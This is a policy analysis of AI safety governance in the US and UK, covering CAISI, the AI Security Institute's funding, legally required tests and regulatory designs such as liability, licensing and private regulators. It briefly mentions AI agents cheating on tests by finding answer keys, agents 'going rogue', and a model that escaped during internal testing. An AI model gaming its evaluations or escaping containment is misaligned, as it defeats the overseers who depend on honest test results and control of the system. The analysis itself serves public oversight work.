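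None of the six groups is specifically about a model's goals, but none of the nine tasks NIST set the consortium in 2023 was either. The two periods are hard to compare further because NIST has not published records of the consortium's meetings or achievements, as FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* points out.

### What CAISI studied, and what it could publish

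In August 2024, the AI Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for joint research on measuring "capabilities and safety risks" and reducing those risks, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute became CAISI in June 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The department also wanted foreign rivals' models checked for back doors and other hidden behaviour.

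An institute that studies only "demonstrable" risks could miss a model's harmful goal, because the goal may not show until the model acts on it. By contrast, a tester can demonstrate that a model writes working attack code.

Observers disagreed about how much changed when the US AI Safety Institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie saw the same core mission under a new name. Representative Jay Obernolte, who wants to make CAISI permanent, said that both versions had "many of the same functions", according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*.

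CAISI's publications give some support to each side. CAISI reported that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption (NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). That report is as much about international competition as about safety. But NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* mentions that CAISI also published an account of how models cheat in tests of their ability to act as agents. Cheating is close to the problem of goals, because the model is pursuing a high score in a way its testers did not intend.

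CAISI seems to have changed little in the first year. It kept the same annual budget, and its head of AI safety is still Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research on OpenAI's models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cites two sources who say CAISI's testing and research carried on as before.

The bigger change came in 2026, when the White House took more control of CAISI. In April it removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they carried out the president's new order on frontier AI, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI kept testing models internally. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that by November CAISI had no permanent leader and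 had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Secrecy probably affects outside researchers more than a new name does. If CAISI finds a better way to catch a model cheating but can't publish it, a university team may spend a year rediscovering it. There can be good reasons to withhold instructions for a cyberattack, but they don't apply to most research on reliable testing.

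### Britain's turn to "security"

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Its announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal uses of AI, including fraud and child sexual abuse images. But the minister responsible, Peter Kyle, said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

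If Hogarth was right, the government was mostly ruling out subjects that the institute had never made a priority. Ten days later Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee that other programmes in his department were addressing bias, including one that funded technical and social remedies. Bias researchers lost a possible place to work at the best-known institute, but the government still supported work on the subject elsewhere.

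A government can evidently adopt the language of security without giving up research on the goals of AI systems. On the day of the renaming, Kyle said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI "could undermine human control", and that losing control of advanced systems would be catastrophic. That summer the institute announced the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers.

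### Where public money goes

The Alignment Project funds work on two questions, which the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets out. The first is how to stop an AI system from doing something dangerous even if it tries, and the second is how to design one that doesn't try. Critics fear that governments will neglect questions like the second.

In February 2026 the fund awarded its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. It had more than £27 million available, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. It also offers computing power and advice from the institute's scientists. Griffin (2026), writing for a commercial grants website in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. If so, about one in 13 succeeded.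 Many researchers were willing to work on alignment if funded, though some of the 60 teams would no doubt have done so without the grants.

The state shares the credit with private backers. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and several philanthropic funders also support the project, and one of its seven listed advisers works at Google DeepMind. These companies need alignment research for their own products, and they may prefer research they can use soon. The list of backers doesn't show whether they influenced which research projects won funding.

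The institute's earlier grants instead funded research on how to protect hospitals, financial markets and other systems that use AI. Twenty projects received up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total (AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*).

Much larger sums followed in the British budget of October 2026. techUK's *Budget Bytes*, from a trade association for technology companies, lists four items in its AI security package:

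| Programme | Funding |
| --- | --- |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million |
| National Cyber Shield, first phase | £60 million |

Biosecurity and cybersecurity therefore receive £295 million of the £415 million, or 71%. But much of this isn't for research on whether AI models are safe. The biosecurity initiative includes a £100 million laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Counting the whole package as AI safety research would greatly exaggerate the shift towards studying dangerous capabilities.

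The budget also funds work closer to the problem of control. Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate cases of AI agents going rogue. If the unit publishes its findings, alignment researchers could have real failures to study.

American public funding is small by comparison. CAISI received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer includes part of a federal loan to reach a total of about $15 million for the year, and says the British institute has almost six times as much. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Obernolte's bill would provide $20 million a year, though he thinks CAISI needs about $100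 million.

With $10 million, CAISI can't shape AI research the way the Atomic Energy Commission shaped reactor research. Most AI safety researchers would still be paid if CAISI lost its entire budget.

### What legally required tests reward

A company that must pass a test has a reason to fund research that helps it pass. This incentive is strongest in China, whose required tests cover political content but not the most extreme dangers. A Chinese developer could pass these tests by spending its whole safety budget on filtering answers, without learning anything about its model's goals.

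The EU's rules are less one-sided because they also cover loss of control. But developers choose most of the tests, and they may well prefer a biology test with a clear score to an open-ended study of whether a model is hiding something. The disclosure laws in California and New York will probably influence research less, since a developer can disclose whatever tests it already runs.

Some researchers give a legal duty as the reason for their work. For example, Paskov and colleagues proposed a taskforce on evaluation standards, starting from the EU AI Act's requirement that developers evaluate their most advanced models. But researchers also cite laws to show that their work is useful, so citing a law in an introduction doesn't prove that it caused the work. The evidence would be stronger if a team dropped one project and began another after a legal duty was introduced.

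Required tests could also reward developers for improving general capability rather than safety, a problem some researchers call safetywashing. Suppose a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, tests whether models can spot dangerous medical advice. An old model scores 60% and a new one scores 80%, only because the new one has more medical knowledge. The developer can report a large gain in safety without having done any safety research. A law that rewarded higher scores would reward this developer, even though the more capable model might also be better at deceiving people.

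One check is to compare each model's safety score with its score on general tests. If the two rise together across dozens of models, the safety benchmark adds little information about safety work. The benchmark can still be useful, since patients, for example, benefit from a model that knows more medicine. The complaint also doesn't apply in the same way to tests of dangerous capabilities, where scores are expected to rise as models improve and a higher score is a warning.

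CAISI's work on cheating adds a newer complication, because an agent that finds the answer key can score well without the ability the test was meant to measure. A regulator who looked only at scores would miss the more worrying fact that the agent cheated. Good capability tests therefore need some of the same methods as research on models' goals, such as reading records of what the model did. Rules that require testers to keep and examine these records might help both the tests and the research.

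### Who gets to study an unreleased model?

Researchers need access to the right models as well as funding. Most outsiders can only send questions to a frontier model after its release, but government testers can get much more access. According to NIST, CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover models before and after release, and developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings.

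These terms suit the study of dangerous capabilities. Testers can learn little about a model's knowledge of viruses if it refuses to discuss them, so they need a version that answers. The terms are less suited to alignment research, because removing safeguards may change the behaviour researchers want to study. A study of how goals form would ideally also use copies of the model saved at several points during training.

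NIST renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to match Lutnick's instructions and the White House's AI plan. The 2024 announcement promised research on reducing risks, while the 2026 one stresses national security and "the state of international AI competition". This is one of the clearest cases of a government changing the terms on which its researchers study private models. The agreements still allow "other research", so they don't forbid work on goals.

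Outsiders can also work with NIST by joining the consortium, but membership comes with conditions. Members may make only one approved public statement about the consortium, and NIST wants to clear outside pieces such as opinion articles before publication, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*. These rules concern what is said about the consortium, so members can presumably still publish their own research. For any national security projects, NIST alone decides who takes part, and members face extra security requirements (PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider*). A foreign student or a critic of the administration might reasonably expect trouble joining.

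Britain's institute has also accepted limits on openness. Kyle said in 2025 that it would test models from any country but could share those results only with allies, not discuss them publicly. Companies do publish some of its findings. Transformer notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, and none from CAISI. That may be because the British institute has more staff, or because companies can choose what they disclose.

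Companies also control much of this access. According to techUK, OpenAI and Anthropic are offering Britain's biosecurity initiative up to £200 million in model credits and access, compared with £165 million from the government. The credits probably cost the companies less than their stated value. Still, free access to models gives scientists a reason to choose biosecurity over subjects without it, whatever the government wants.

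### Would the field have moved anyway?

New AI capabilities are the strongest rival explanation for the interest in cybersecurity. The White House, for example, gave security officials a larger role largely because of Mythos. In October 2026 governments and companies shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many sites use. The British government announced its security package two days later, though it must have planned most of the spending earlier. The shutdown shows why researchers would want to study AI hacking even if no official asked them to.

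Companies had their own reasons to support government testing. techUK asked for more money for the AI Security Institute before the budget. In the United States, OpenAI talked to officials about preserving CAISI's power when security agencies were gaining influence. A developer may prefer scientists it already works with to an intelligence agency that could delay its products. Companies and the government can push researchers in the same direction even if neither has persuaded the other.

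Published counts of research papers can't separate these causes. *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) reports that an October 2024 search of a large database found more than 220,000 papers on AI, about 6,000 of which also mentioned governance or regulation. Only 510 dealt with the kinds of system that the EU AI Act bans or treats as high-risk. Education was the most common subject, and "ChatGPT" was among the central keywords, which suggests that a popular product drew researchers' attention at least as much as the law did. The study covers governance rather than technical safety, and ends before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began. It also has no comparison group, so it can't show what researchers would have studied without the Act.

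A better study would compare the number of papers on risks the EU's code names with the number on similar risks it leaves out, before and after the first public draft. Suppose papers on the named risks rose from 100 to 180 a year, while papers on the others rose from 100 to 150. The code might then explain 30 of the extra 80 papers. The study would also need to check whether the gap was larger among teams that work with companies selling in Europe, and whether it began before the draft appeared. Cybersecurity would be a poor test case because models' hacking abilities improved so much over the same years, but harmful manipulation might be a better one.

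The British alignment grants would allow a cleaner test if the institute scored its applicants. Researchers could then compare teams that narrowly won a grant with teams that narrowly missed one, since the two groups should be similar in most other ways. If the losing teams went on to publish almost as much on alignment as the winners, the fund mainly paid for work that would have happened anyway. If they turned to other subjects, the government changed what the winners studied. The institute could release the scores without naming the losing teams, and the first papers should appear within a year or two.

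## Which designs limit both company influence and political control?

A legislature that writes an AI safety rule must decide who judges whether a model is safe and who can stop it. Officials with that power can use it for political ends, and companies or the evaluators they pay can use it to protect themselves. The main designs differ in how much of each risk they leave.

### Disclosure duties

Disclosure rules give officials the least power. In *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, Restrepo (2026) says the bill would require large developers to publish their thresholds for catastrophic risk, their risk assessments, and how they secure models, respond to incidents and decide on deployment. Developers would also report safety incidents to the federal government, and state attorneys general could choose to receive the reports. That would make it harder for a federal official sympathetic to a developer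 to suppress a report.

The weakness of publication requirements is that nobody has to act on what a developer publishes, and the developer writes most of it. It is too early to tell whether publication under California's and New York's laws changes what developers do. In an older, discouraging case, the Atomic Energy Commission had to publish its safety advisers' reports but persuaded the advisers to hold back an awkward letter.

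Disclosure can also restrain the government, if officials have to publish every request to delay a model.

### Liability in place of approval

Under a liability system, a developer can release a model when it chooses and pays damages if a court later finds it responsible for harm. No official can delay the release, and there is no agency for companies to win over. Companies can still ask legislators to cap the damages, as the nuclear industry did.

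American law already handles AI harms through lawsuits by default. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, by Dean Ball, credits this system with letting courts respond to harms as they appear. But most cases end in dismissal or settlement, so they set few precedents, and juries award very different sums for similar injuries. Only about half the money reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries.

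Ball objects mainly to holding developers liable when customers misuse a model. A telephone company doesn't pay when someone commits fraud by telephone, and intelligence has far more uses than a telephone. Ball imagines a spring whose water gives apes human intelligence, and asks whether the person who sells the water should be responsible for everything the drinkers do. The comparison is weaker for closed models, because their developers can monitor use and train a model to refuse. Open-weight developers can't monitor use, so Ball expects courts to hold them liable no matter how careful they were. Liability could therefore be a barrier to entry too.

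Liability also works poorly for the largest harms. Suppose, using invented figures, that a release has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion in damage and a delay would cost the developer $200 million. The expected damage is $500 million, so a developer that had to pay all of it would wait. But if the developer would go bankrupt after paying $10 billion, its own expected loss is only $100 million, so it does better by releasing the model. Compulsory insurance would narrow this gap if insurers were willing to sell enough coverage.

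### Licensing by statute

A licensing law can stop a model before it hurts anyone. In June Amodei argued for a federal agency like the FAA with the power to block unsafe models, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted a similar federal power and a legal duty of care for AI companies. Their draft would also override state AI laws.

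Licensing can shut out rivals, as the Civil Aeronautics Board's airline certificates did, and a president could also use it to punish a company. Three conditions reduce these dangers. Published criteria let outsiders see whether officials treated two models alike. Deadlines stop officials from blocking a product by ignoring its application. Court review makes officials give reasons that a judge can test.

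Each condition has a drawback. Adam Thierer of R Street warns in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that companies may do no more than meet a government standard, which he calls "a false baseline of safety". If the agency misses a deadline, automatic approval would reward a developer for swamping it with paperwork, while automatic refusal would reward the agency for doing nothing. Letting only a judge extend the deadline is probably the best compromise.

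Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026) describes protections for environmental permit applicants in a bill that went to the president in December. The bill sets deadlines for agencies, limits their power to revoke permits, and lets applicants sue if discriminatory policies delay them. A similar right to sue would help an AI developer that thought officials had singled it out. Limiting revocation would be a bad idea for AI, because a model's dangers may appear only after release. The bill also restricts who can challenge a permit and gives them 150 days to do so. If similar restrictions meant that only developers could easily go to court over AI licences, officials would have more reason to fear refusing a model than approving one.

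### Private regulators that compete

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose putting private regulators between the government and AI companies. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such a system would cover. The government sets the outcome it wants and licenses several private regulators that can show they achieve it. Every AI company must hire one but can choose which. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency, and the government can suspend or revoke the licence of any that misses the required outcome.

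Hadfield and Clark use biological weapons as an example. The government announces a deadline for every frontier developer to have a contract with a licensed testing company. A public expert group decides which testers can give high confidence that a model won't help terrorists make certain toxins. The group keeps re-examining the testers' methods and tightens the criteria as the science improves.

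Officials in this system set goals and judge regulators, so they have fewer chances to interfere with a particular model. A regulator with licences in several countries would also depend less on any one government. But regulators may go easy on companies to win their business. As warnings, Hadfield and Clark cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which had no formal government oversight and were shielded from liability for their errors, and the delegated certification of Boeing's 737 MAX. They also concede that competition may fail if only two or three companies build a given kind of AI, which is close to the situation at the frontier.

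*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to study how a government should reward such regulators. In its model, a regulator can spend 1 unit on good testing, which catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, or spend nothing and catch none. Companies see which option the regulator chose. In the cases that matter most, they behave safely only if the testing is good.

Suppose the government pays regulators a bounty of 1.2 units for each unsafe company they catch. A regulator that spends 1 unit to do its job well deters companies from taking risks, so it catches none and loses the unit it spent. A regulator that does its job badly also catches none but spends nothing. Regulators therefore learn to stop making the effort, and companies go back to taking risks.

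"Vigilant incentives" reverse this. The government always pays the 1.2 units, but takes them back if a regulator missed unsafe behaviour. The good regulator now earns 0.2 units, and the bad one earns nothing. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of good testing.

This is a useful warning against paying only for violations caught, but the result depends on the government finding out what a regulator missed, so the government still needs capable testers of its own. Deciding when to take money back also gives officials some room for favouritism. If companies would take risks whatever the regulator did, good testing would not be profitable at this rate. The simulations have 50 regulators and 50 AI companies that copy whoever does best, which is far more than there are at the frontier.

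The FRONTIER Act borrows from this design. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill because it would license competing verifiers and let the government revoke their licences if their work failed in practice. According to PolicyRisk, verifiers would also face conflict-of-interest rules, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, would monitor whether there were enough verifiers.

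### A voluntary bargain

Ball, who held a fellowship at Fathom, adapted the idea into a voluntary scheme for developers. A private body would set safety standards and audit each member every year. In return, members would be immune from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused their models. A member would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

The immunity wouldn't cover harm from a developer's own use of a model, including harm from a model that escaped during internal testing, so OpenAI would still have been liable for the break-in at Hugging Face. Ball also suggests legislators could weaken or remove the immunity for the largest harms, such as those above $500 million in damage.

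A government commission would license the private bodies. To keep politics out, Ball would let it judge only their technical competence and conduct, and would not give it broad power to make rules. If it revoked a body's licence, every developer that body had certified would lose its immunity. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid lax bodies, since a competitor's accident could end their own immunity.

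The threat to revoke a licence may not be credible with so few frontier developers. If one body certified most of them, revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits, so the commission might never do it. A president who controlled enough of the appointments could also use the threat against a company he disliked. Because developers could decline to join, no official could use the scheme to block a model, but it also couldn't stop a reckless developer that stayed out.

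### An industry body like the brokers' regulator

American stockbrokers answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that the industry pays for and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI. TechCentral reports that the frontier developers would fund it, but independent technical experts would hold a majority on its board. At first, developers would submit their models voluntarily for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Startups and academic systems would be exempt.

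The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI quickly endorsed the idea, and Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering something similar. By September OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working on it together, according to Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l’IA* (2026). Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a small group of companies shouldn't define the rules for everyone. Gomez competes with them, but his objection is fair, because they would pay for the body and know most about what it would test. Hassabis has also suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown, which raises the same cartel problem as Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver.

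According to TechCentral, critics also worry that Washington would keep political control and merely gain a smoother way to exercise it. Once models had to pass the review, the body would be deciding which ones to approve, whatever its legal form. It would also find it hard to be independent of the government. Le360 quotes the law professor Andrew Tuch, who points out that the SEC must approve FINRA's rules.

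Supporters can reply that written rules and an independent board would be a great improvement on private phone calls from officials. That would depend on which decisions officials could overrule. A president would find it hard to single out one company if officials approved the rules in advance and left decisions on individual models to the board, but the board would offer little protection if officials could reverse those decisions.

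In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) draws on financial crises to argue that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight.

### Safeguards that fit any design

All of these designs need people who understand the models and don't work for the companies. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that even their private regulators would need expert public supervisors. Public funding makes such experts less dependent on companies but more dependent on politicians. For example, officials told CAISI to stop publishing. Multi-year funding, with a legal right to publish, would help reduce both kinds of dependence.

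Rules on moving between companies and regulators involve a similar compromise, because many of the best-qualified people have worked at a frontier developer. Ball suggests requiring staff to sell their shares in AI companies, keeping recent industry employees off the boards of private regulators, and capping the proportion of staff with an industry background. Written limits also make it harder for a government to remove one person for past ties that it overlooks in others.

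Developers shouldn't choose or pay their own evaluators. In Hadfield and Clark's market, developers do both, and the FRONTIER Act would have each very large developer hire its own verifier. In June, Anthropic suggested a common fund and assigned evaluators, which would avoid this. Two evaluators would also catch more flaws than one. If each missed a dangerous flaw 40% of the time, both would miss it only 16% of the time, provided their mistakes were unrelated. But two evaluators who ran the same tests would tend to miss the same flaws.

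Exemptions should depend on risk as well as company size. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, would cover systems trained with more than $100 million of computing power and companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from them, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. Any revenue test like this would miss a small company with a dangerous model. Legislators could exempt small companies from audits and paperwork but still let the government stop any dangerous model.

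Expiry dates would make legislators revisit a computing threshold before it became useless, but each renewal would also give lobbyists another chance to weaken the law. Expiry dates are easier to justify for emergency orders, where they force officials to defend a restriction or let it end.

### A dangerous model, a week before release

Suppose that seven days before a model's release, an outside evaluator finds that a simple trick makes the model write working attacks on hospital computers. The table shows what would happen next under three of the systems.

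| | Liability | Statutory licensing | Executive discretion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides? | The company's executives | An agency that Congress has named | Officials the president chooses |
| On what evidence? | The evaluator's report and the company's own tests | The report and the company's reply, judged by published criteria | Whatever officials find persuasive, perhaps in secret |
| Who can appeal? | In practice nobody before release, then either side in a later lawsuit | The company, and outsiders if the law allows it | The company, but only against a formal order |
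| How quickly could the government stop the release? | It couldn't | Within days | Within hours |

Under liability, the report would be important evidence in a later trial that the company could foresee the harm. This gives the company a good reason to postpone the release, but also a reason not to invite an evaluator at all. Under Ball's scheme, releasing the model anyway might count as recklessness and end the company's immunity.

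A licensing agency would refuse approval until the company fixed the flaw. If the evaluator was wrong, the company could lose weeks of sales before a court agreed. The FRONTIER Act would reach a similar result through an emergency order. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), a verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. In this case, that would leave at least four days to act.

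Executive discretion is the fastest system, and speed could save lives. But an official might just ask a company to wait, as happened with GPT-5.6, and a company that agrees to a request has no order to challenge. The Center for American Progress says a president could abuse this power by, for example, holding back one company's model while letting through one from a rival his family had invested in, or by giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model and denying it to the Democrats.

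The main trade-off is between stopping a dangerous model in time and checking the officials who stop it. Liability protects companies from officials, but leaves the public to rely on the company's judgement. Executive discretion makes companies depend on officials' judgement instead, while protecting the public from companies. Licensing can do better than either, but only if the agency can act within days and a court can review its decision soon afterwards.

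### Would Congress limit the president's power?

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model. The government would have to disclose each restriction, the company could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to override it. These limits would apply whatever legal authority the president used. Otherwise, officials who disliked the limits could avoid them by using existing export controls and sending another letter like the one Anthropic received in June.

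If the June controls had been limited to two weeks, the government would have had to persuade a judge to extend them or let Fable 5 return five days sooner. The Center thinks such limits should also apply to open-weight models. An expiry date is riskier for those models, because the developer can't recall them if the order lapses and the danger turns out to be real.

The Center describes the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to deal with some of these problems. Both would put emergency powers into a statute:

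- The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The threshold of harm, according to PolicyRisk, is the one in California's law: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Defying an order could bring civil penalties of up to $10 million. The bill would also displace state laws on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to BillTrack50.
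- The AI Kill Switch Act would make developers keep the ability to slow or shut down their models. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and Reason reports fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying.

The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk limits what the government can order, because a court could compare an order with it. Consultation under the AI Kill Switch Act is a much weaker limit, since the president can dismiss all three officials involved. Fathom wants the FRONTIER Act to also let the government make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent. That would better protect the public from a careless developer, but it would also give officials more opportunities to interfere.

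The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), and Congress had not passed it by early December. A law limiting a president's power would need either his signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. In September Trump dismissed the AI companies' calls for regulation and called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).
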